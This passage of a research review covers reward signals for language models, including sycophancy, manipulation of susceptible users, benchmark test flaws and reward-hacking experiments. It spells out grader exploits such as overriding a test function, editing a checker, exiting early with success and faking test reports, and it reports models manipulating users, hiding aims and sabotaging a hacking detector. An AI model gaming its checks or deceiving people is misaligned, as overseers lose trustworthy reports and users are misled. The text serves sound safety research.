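They used this reward to train Llama-3.1-8B with several methods. The table gives the results for a form of DPO that collects new preference pairs as the policy changes.

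| Task | Starting model | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is an average of relative improvements over the middle column. The absolute gains are about two to four points, from a low base.

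Unlike most work in this area, the project also included a test with real users, in which 201 crowd workers wrote documents with one of the three models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the starting model. One user of the starting model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while a user of the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already given.

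Another result is consistent with that complaint. On questions that people had labelled as clear or ambiguous, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. Wu and colleagues describe its accuracy on clear questions as high, which seems too favourable given that it asked for clarification on more than a quarter of them.

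### Learning from how conversations end

Simulating the rest of the conversation for every candidate reply is expensive, and someone has to build a believable user. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose learning from recorded conversations instead:

1. The developer deploys the policy and records complete conversations and their outcomes, such as whether the customer's problem was solved.
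2. Each reply receives the final outcome as its label, multiplied by 0.9 for every further turn the conversation took.
3. A reward model learns to predict this label from the conversation so far and the reply.
4. GRPO trains the policy on single replies, using the reward model's predictions as rewards. The developer then deploys the new policy and repeats the process.

If a seller gets 80% of the asking price two turns later, the current reply earns a reward of 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. Accepting 70% at once earns 0.70, so this reward favors a quick sale at a lower price.

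The predicted label is called a Q-value, and it accounts for what happens later in the conversation. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q-value as the old policy's at every point in a conversation, then the new policy does at least as well overall. This is because switching from the old policy to the new one turn by turn never lowers the expected outcome. The proof assumes accurate Q-values, but in practice they are estimated from replies that the old policy tended to write, so they become less reliable as the policy changes. Using new conversations in every round limits this problem.

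The experiment used six negotiation games. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 played both sides, but only one side learned. The experiment ran for four rounds of 400 conversations. The table shows the outcome on new scenarios, after the discount for length.

| Game | Before training | One turn at a time | Outcome-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
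| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Looking ahead made little difference when the parties negotiated only over price, but it mattered more in three of the four games with several things to trade. In the camping supplies game, a simpler method that learned only from whether the parties reached agreement did best, with 0.54. The trained negotiators closed deals sooner and on better terms for themselves. In two games, they also revealed their own priorities less often and made more use of what the other side had disclosed.

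Training produced that tactic without anyone programming it, because the reward counted only the trained side's share and keeping quiet raised that share. Jiang and colleagues mention both solved support problems and purchases as possible outcomes for a deployed system, and the method would train the system toward either one. A customer wants the support problem solved but may be better off without the purchase.

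### Users as the source of reward

Chatbot users constantly produce feedback that developers can collect for free. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which of its assistant's replies would receive a "love" reaction. The training data contained a million conversations, 100,000 of which had such a reaction. Rewarding the assistant for predicted love reactions, as well as for helpfulness and safety, raised actual love reactions by 28% in a live test.

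The reward model had learned to predict positive reactions to warmth and to the ends of pleasant conversations. It gave high scores to emotional farewells, including one that told the user to "keep shining your light". Users often give a farewell a heart because the conversation before it went well, but training a policy on the predicted reaction alone would reward early, affectionate goodbyes whether or not the policy had helped. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and Meta's researchers considered it useful only for tone and style.

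*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team looked for more informative reactions by collecting 125,528 working sessions between Alibaba's senior engineers and a coding assistant. An engineer who writes "no, revert it" or rephrases the same request is judging the previous reply. A judge model labelled each of the engineers' messages as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that supported the label and note separately whether the criticism was fair. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, since people whose code works usually move on to the next task.

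The team expected a stronger policy to exploit any reward model trained on these labels, so it trained on the sessions directly. The simplest method imitates all the assistant's work but gives less weight to work that users rejected. Ordinary imitation averaged 41.8% across three public benchmarks. Giving rejected work a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, presumably because even rejected sessions contain a lot of good code.

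Training worked better when it raised the probability of the stretches that users approved, lowered the probability of those they rejected, and imitated the neutral ones. On a private Alibaba benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% with ordinary imitation to 28.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real bugs, it rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. Both versions learned from the same sessions, so the gain comes from the labels. The gain may be larger on the private benchmark partly because its tasks and the training sessions come from the same company.

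This training is offline and uses past sessions, so it doesn't test how reliable the signal would remain if a policy were trained for thousands of updates to please engineers. But engineers have an advantage over most chatbot users because they run the code and soon find out if it fails.

Many conversations also contain no user reaction usable for training. In *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, Zhang (2025) trained a reward model to predict the quality of a booking bot's replies, then used it to train the bot further on unrated conversations. In one test, 30 real conversations were enough for a measurable gain.

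### Too much of a learned reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward model. Having people rate every version of a policy would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it pick the better reply in each pair and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

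They did this both with reinforcement learning and by generating n replies and keeping the one that the proxy liked best. For the latter, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. Choosing the best of 10,000 lowers it to about 0.81. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in their experiments and acted much like stopping early.

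Selection is part of the explanation. A proxy's score is the true quality plus an error, so the reply with the highest score tends to have a large error in its favor. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, half of an exceptional score is error on average, but the other half is real quality, so selecting for higher scores still improves replies. Quality falls only if extreme scores come mainly from error, which is plausible for replies unlike any the raters saw.

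Rewarding length is a common error of this kind. Raters often prefer longer replies because they contain more, and reward models learn to reward length as well as content. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer outputs explained much of the improvement in reward in three settings. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains that reward models had brought in the paper's evaluations, although the evaluators were language models, which may share the preference for length. The problem persisted in 2026, when the Qwen team's web-page judges rewarded ever longer styling code.

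Raters can also introduce sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also from 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of human choices and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Optimising against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

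Even a slight preference for agreeable replies can affect training. Suppose raters who can't check a claim choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable reply's reward is only 0.20 higher. But if half the replies in a GRPO group agree with the user, half don't and they are otherwise equal, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the rewards differed by 2.

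Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. Both reactions would count as success in a system trained on user feedback. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o the same year because it flattered users.

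### Manipulating the users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation, in settings resembling ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

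Training can favor manipulation even when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from half of all users, while a manipulative reply gets one from every susceptible user and nobody else. A policy that manipulates everyone gets 2% approval. A policy that identifies susceptible users from their messages and manipulates only them gets 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 51%, so training favors it over the honest policy, which gets 50%. The developer sees approval rise by only one percentage point, and a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

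The experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a weakness in a small group of users. It can't show how many real people have the weakness, because the researchers chose how many of the simulated users had it. It also can't show how long real people would take to notice, or whether they would complain, leave or warn others.

The same limits apply to the positive results. Real people often discover what they want as they go, but a simulated user has a goal written in its instructions, and it doesn't get bored or regret a decision a month later. If the simulator is a language model that reports a better mood after reading a certain phrase, a policy can raise the mood score by repeating that phrase, and the simulation won't show whether a grieving person would feel better. Jiang and colleagues avoided simulated users inside their training loop partly because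 faithful ones are hard to build, though their own negotiating partner was also a language model. Even the human study by Wu and colleagues consisted of single paid sessions of about half an hour, which is too short to reveal dependence or a slow loss of trust.

### When people are the judges

Training a model on human approval can also lead it to mislead real people, even when nobody intends it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2024), compared models before and after such training. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer about a long text, or a program for a contest problem, was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programs.

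The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for, and some passed every test the evaluators tried.

A patient expert with no time limit would have caught more errors, but the people who supply preference data also work under time pressure, as do most users. Before training, approval was a usable proxy for correctness because wrong programs tended to look wrong. Training on approval removed the visible signs of error but left many of the errors, so graders became less reliable at judging the trained model's outputs.

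## Audits of the tests themselves

HumanEval, the Python benchmark used in several of the experiments above, has about ten tests for each of its 164 problems. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a tool called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764, creating HumanEval+. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and wrote about 30 awkward inputs, and software made small random changes to them to produce about a thousand more. A program passed if its outputs matched those of a corrected reference solution.

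Nearly all of the 26 models they tested scored lower. The table converts the results for three of them into counts, with one program per problem. A program counts as wrong if it failed the longer test suite.

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Wrong programs that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 of 39 (51%) |

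About one in seven of GPT-4's passing programs was wrong. This differs from the false positive rate, a, in the theory section, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. That rate was about half for GPT-4 and much lower for StarCoder, a weaker model. A strong model solves the easy problems, so its remaining mistakes are probably concentrated on unusual inputs that a few tests don't cover. The same test suite can therefore become a worse verifier as the policy improves, even if the policy never games it.

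Choosing the right tests mattered more than having hundreds of them. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced suite of about 16 tests per problem, chosen for the code they exercised and the bugs they caught, close to its 76.2% on the full set. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%). One, a date checker, rejected the 31st of every month because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests had exposed the error.

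### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench and its variants, like the training environments of SWE-Universe, test models on real software projects. The model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests taken from the maintainers' own fix check the result. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out unfair tasks, which produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. But the maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one.

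In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed along with their fix. When the team ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. The team then used PatchDiff, a method in which a language model writes tests meant to pass with the maintainers' fix and fail with the generated patch. PatchDiff found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the maintainers' fixes.

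A difference isn't necessarily an error. The team inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a mathematics library that reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch disabled the check in the mode where this happened, so the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. If the 77 patches are typical, between 8% and 28% of all passing patches were wrong in ways that PatchDiff could detect, depending on how many of the uncertain ones were wrong.

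Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough audit in *SWE-ABS*, using a language model to write tests for the code that each fix affects. The model then wrote subtly wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it fifth, and the new top score was 65.4%. If the original and new tests rejected only wrong patches, about 36% of wrong patches had passed the original tests. Tests added by an earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the error rate an audit reports depends heavily on how thorough its tests are.

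A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The same method lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which requires larger changes in several programming languages.

Stricter tests can also be wrong. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass. Whether the newly rejected patches are faulty depends on where the tests' expected answers come from. In SWE-ABS, the expected answers come from the maintainers' fix. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks, which required some peculiarity of that fix.

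Whether a rejected patch is wrong can still be a judgment call. The new tests rejected 25 patches to Django, a web framework, for not converting a database password to text, an omission that causes a failure if the password is a number. The maintainers' fix does convert it, but the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the bug report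 never uses that name, so a fix that gives the function a different name fails.

The 59.4% can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty.

A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added it in a later version. If used in training, such a test would reward memory or a lucky guess and penalise competent work that used a different name.

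OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Tests that checked too little were the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the first review and 9.4% according to the second, so most faults made tasks unfairly hard. The best model still passed 80.3% of the tasks, which is more than the share of sound ones, so it must have passed some broken tasks.

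*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in which the tests require a bug. The project had an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark uses the project's tests from before the developers fixed it, so a correct program fails them.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve measured both kinds of error on SWE-Bench Pro. Ten model configurations attempted 30 random tasks three times each, and a judge model decided whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the right ones. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, and the judge model can also be wrong. If these rates are accurate, 1 − a − b = 0.675, so on average the tests would still push a policy towards correct fixes. But when a task's tests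 require a name that isn't in the task description, almost every correct fix fails.

### What maintainers would accept

A patch can pass every test and still be rejected by the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches (265 of which had passed the tests) for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the human fixes that the projects had originally accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

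The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were false positives because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to measure.

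The models had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, five developers judged each of 189 patches and all five agreed on only 118.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 bugs, and they would have accepted a failing patch for only one bug. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR's maintainers also applied their full standard for accepting code, so a fix that worked but was untidy would count as rightly rejected by the tests. With only 27 bugs, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

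### Auditing the tasks used in training

Most audits study benchmarks, since companies rarely publish their training tasks. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, is an exception. The team built a judge agent that explores a task's environment, reads the tests and runs commands. It then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. The bad tasks included some whose instructions referred to a private Slack discussion and some whose tests expected a typo in the output.

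The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels. In the table, precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved.

| Information given to the judge | Clear instruction: precision, recall | Matching tests: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task and environment | 95.5%, 92.2% | 73.5%, 76.6% |
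| The same, with worked examples | 100%, 85.7% | 78.7%, 78.7% |
| The same, with the maintainers' fix as well | 100%, 83.1% | 75.9%, 87.2% |

Judging whether the tests match the task is harder, because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests cover. Even when the judge had the most information, people considered the tests mismatched in about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it had approved.

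The team also had a Qwen model attempt each task in SWE-ReBench, another collection of real bugs, several times. Bad tasks were much more common among those it never solved than among those it usually solved. A developer who assumes that tasks with a solve rate of zero are hard, and saves them for a stronger policy, will save many of the worst ones. While every attempt fails, such a task only wastes computing time. But if one attempt passes by guessing an unstated requirement or tampering with the tests, GRPO reinforces it strongly, as it does any lone success.

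Compared with training on unfiltered tasks, training on the filtered ones improved an internal Qwen model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left its results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. The gains could come from cleaner rewards. They could also come from the filter removing many tasks that the policy never solves, which leaves more attempts for tasks it can learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The gain on Pro is also hard to interpret if close to a third of that benchmark is broken.

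### Graders that a model can tamper with

All the faults so far concern what the tests check. A separate fault arises when the model can interfere with the grader. Writing more tests doesn't fix this, because a submission that can change the reported results will pass any number of them. Protecting the grader still leaves the earlier faults, such as a prime function that passes by storing the five expected answers.

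Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, searched for this second kind of fault with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions, then looks for places where the scoring relies on something the tested model can influence. Finally, it writes an exploit that must work through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

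BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Some flaws were weaknesses in the scoring rules, such as loose text matching, and didn't involve tampering. The most damaging flaws usually came from running the model and the evaluator in the same environment, or from trusting the output of code that the model could alter. For example, SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same container where it applies the submitted patch, so a patch can change what the testing software reports.

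A second agent then repaired each benchmark. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found ways around most of them, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. The share reached zero on WebArena (web browsing) and OSWorld (desktop computer use), though a better attacker than BenchJack might still find exploits there.

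The four benchmarks where patching worked well already had good separation between model and evaluator. For others, including SWE-bench Verified, Wang and colleagues concluded that patching the code wasn't enough and that the evaluation had to be redesigned.

### From a flaw to a learned exploit

BenchJack's agent had instructions to look for exploits, but a policy in training has none and can learn an exploit only if one turns up in its rollouts. Most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and a policy is much more likely to come across one that affects every task.

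Suppose one attempt in 10,000 uses a particular exploit. In a run the size of those by Li and colleagues, with about 786,000 attempts at 3,521 problems, an exploit that works on every problem would turn up about 79 times, even before reinforcement made it more common. Each problem gets only about 220 attempts, so an exploit that works on just one problem would have about a 2% chance of turning up there. This may partly explain why Zhang's leaky tests, whose errors differed from problem to problem, did so little harm. An audit of the tests can count both kinds of flaw, but it can't measure how often attempts will use an exploit, because that depends on the policy.

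The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

An audit may also underestimate the errors that matter in training, because it usually examines patches that were not optimised against the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 bug-fixing tasks in which a system revised its patches until they passed a set of generated tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of passing patches rose from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed separate hidden tests rose from 50 to 64. Before revision, 22% of the passing patches failed the hidden tests, compared with 14 of the net 22 passes that revision added. With GPT-4o, 13 of the net 22 added passes failed.

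## Training experiments with loopholes left open

Several groups have trained models in environments with a known loophole in the verifier to see whether the models learn to exploit it. A separate check measures whether the model really did the task. Comparing its score with the verifier's shows when cheating starts and how fast it grows. Some groups then tested whether the trained models also behaved differently outside those environments.

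### A puzzle with an editable checker

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target using each given number exactly once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 38, one answer is 5 × 7 + 3. The model receives two Python files and can rewrite both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the checker. The model earns the reward if the checker returns True. It can get this result by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to 15 and answering 3 + 5 + 7, or by making the checker return True for everything. The team also tests every answer against the original puzzle but doesn't use this true reward in training.

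Of eight models trained directly on the game with GRPO, six got better at the puzzles and two learned to cheat. The team then took models that hadn't cheated and, before GRPO, fine-tuned them on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare a smaller model. o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The team kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the checker, as many developers would, so the cheats stayed in. Fewer than 200 examples, about 1.2% of the data, were cheats.

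The fine-tuned models rarely cheated at first, but most began to within about 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 85% of puzzles, or 96% when it always chose the most probable token. As cheating spread, the share of puzzles solved correctly fell sharply, and some models stopped using correct methods they already had. The team then removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the puzzles, which shows that those examples caused the cheating.

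GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how so few examples could matter. If a model cheats in 1.2% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains at least one cheat about 9% of the time, and GRPO strongly reinforces an attempt that is the only success in its group. The same edit to the checker also works on every puzzle, while an honest solver has to work out each puzzle separately.

Some models were less prone to cheating. Llama-3.1-8B never started cheating, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 examples, 5% of which were cheats, it later cheated about 80% of the time.

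The examples also influenced how the models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checker, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. On HumanEval, the models instead stored the answers to the visible tests. Among programs that passed those tests, the share that a judge model flagged as cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. These increases are large, but the exact figures are uncertain because the judge's agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

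### A test function that the model can replace

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, studied a less obvious loophole. They gave Qwen3-4B programming problems and told it that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution. If the solution defines its own `run_tests()`, that function replaces the real one, and an empty one lets any solution pass. The prompt didn't mention this. The team ran the real tests separately, which let them sort the attempts into five outcomes.

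| Outcome | Passes the real tests | Replaces the test function | Passes its own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | – |
| Correct, with attempted hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attempted hacking | No | Yes | No |
| Incorrect | No | No | – |

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of attempts, or about once every four updates at 256 attempts per update. Yet in every run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after 80 to 100 updates. On new problems, the trained model hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. The team changed the function's name for this evaluation, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorised name.

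Harder problems made hacking more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up, reports ten runs of the experiment at each of several difficulty levels. When the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, all ten runs ended in hacking. When it could solve 49%, six of the ten did, and hacking began about 70 updates later on average. A successful hack earns the same reward on any problem, while honest attempts earn less on hard ones, so hacking has a bigger advantage there.

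The follow-up also includes a medical chatbot. Each patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is right half the time. A reply earns 1 if it agrees with a real physician's answer and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient, which imitates a judge who is swayed by flattery. The model became sycophantic. Wong and colleagues call this suboptimal because correct answers earn more, but agreeing was the better strategy for a model with so little medical knowledge. Always agreeing with the patient earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, and the untrained model answered only about a quarter of the training questions correctly. The model also picked up habits that the reward didn't directly favor, such as telling patients they were absolutely right.

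### Models that were slow to cheat

The research group EleutherAI had much more trouble producing reward hacking. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the solution really works. The problem descriptions contain disguised hints about the exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Some apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the faulty verifier had missed.

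Qwen3-4B, from the same model family, learned to replace its test function within 100 updates. One likely reason for the difference is that replacing the function worked on every problem, whereas a trick that worked on one of EleutherAI's verifiers might fail on the other 25.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry the habit of exploiting loopholes from one problem to another. To test this, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 of 26 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%.

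### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and found that some also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means pursuing aims that the developers didn't intend, and it is called emergent here because the models were trained only on a narrow task.

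*School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), tested whether examples of reward hacking have the same effect by fine-tuning models on short conversations in which the assistant games a stated grading rule. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), describes one of the tasks, which was to write a thank-you note that would be scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), the models went on to hack unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, and some but not all became misaligned in other ways. A later study, *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025), used 8,993 tasks and found that training on minor hacks greatly increased more serious ones.

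In both studies, the models imitated cheats that someone had written for them. The best-known experiment with reinforcement learning is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They proceeded as follows:

1. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it knowledge of three hacks. In one version they trained it further on text that included invented documents describing the hacks, and in another they described the hacks in the prompt.
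2. They applied reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training runs, chosen because the hacks worked there.
3. They tracked how often the model hacked and how often it misbehaved on six unrelated evaluations. These included general questions, requests from malicious users, and simulated office work in which the model could frame a colleague or disrupt a system for monitoring AI.
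4. They gave some of the hacking models ordinary safety training and repeated the evaluations.

One hack returned an object that compares as equal to anything, so it passed any check against the right answer. Another ended the program with a success signal before the tests had run. The third changed a configuration file so that the testing software reported failed tests as passed.

The model learned to hack, and its misbehavior on the other evaluations rose sharply at the same point in training. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims from its developers in about half of its responses. When the team had it work on the code for their own paper, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The training had not rewarded either behavior. Safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still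 misbehaved on agentic tasks.

One explanation is that human writing associates cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on other bad traits. The best evidence for this comes from inoculation prompting, a remedy covered in a later section. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but mostly didn't become misaligned in other ways.

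Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same pattern in the open model Llama-3.3-70B in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the available hacks in the prompt. After 24 updates, the model was hacking almost every time in the runs where it had learned to hack. Its misalignment score, an average of ten measures of misbehavior, rose as hacking increased in those runs, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

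### Frequent hacking without wider misalignment

The main evidence on the other side comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of hackable coding environments without telling them that hacks existed. Both learned to hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. In one environment, the researchers varied the tests so that no single trick should work everywhere, but the models still found one. They replaced the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success.

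The reward hacking partly carried over to new tasks, including a chess game that a model could win by cheating. But on the six evaluations from the Anthropic paper, misbehavior stayed at roughly zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke wider misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking was completely unacceptable, so that each hack would be an act of disobedience. The hack rate fell for a while and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the instruction.

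They think that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, without acquiring a new character. In new environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. The choice of models is probably not the main reason the result differs from Anthropic's, because both models became broadly misaligned when the pair fine-tuned them on bad examples. The lack of documents about hacking might have mattered, but Anthropic also found misalignment when it described the hacks only in the prompt. The training may also have been too weak, or too focused on software.

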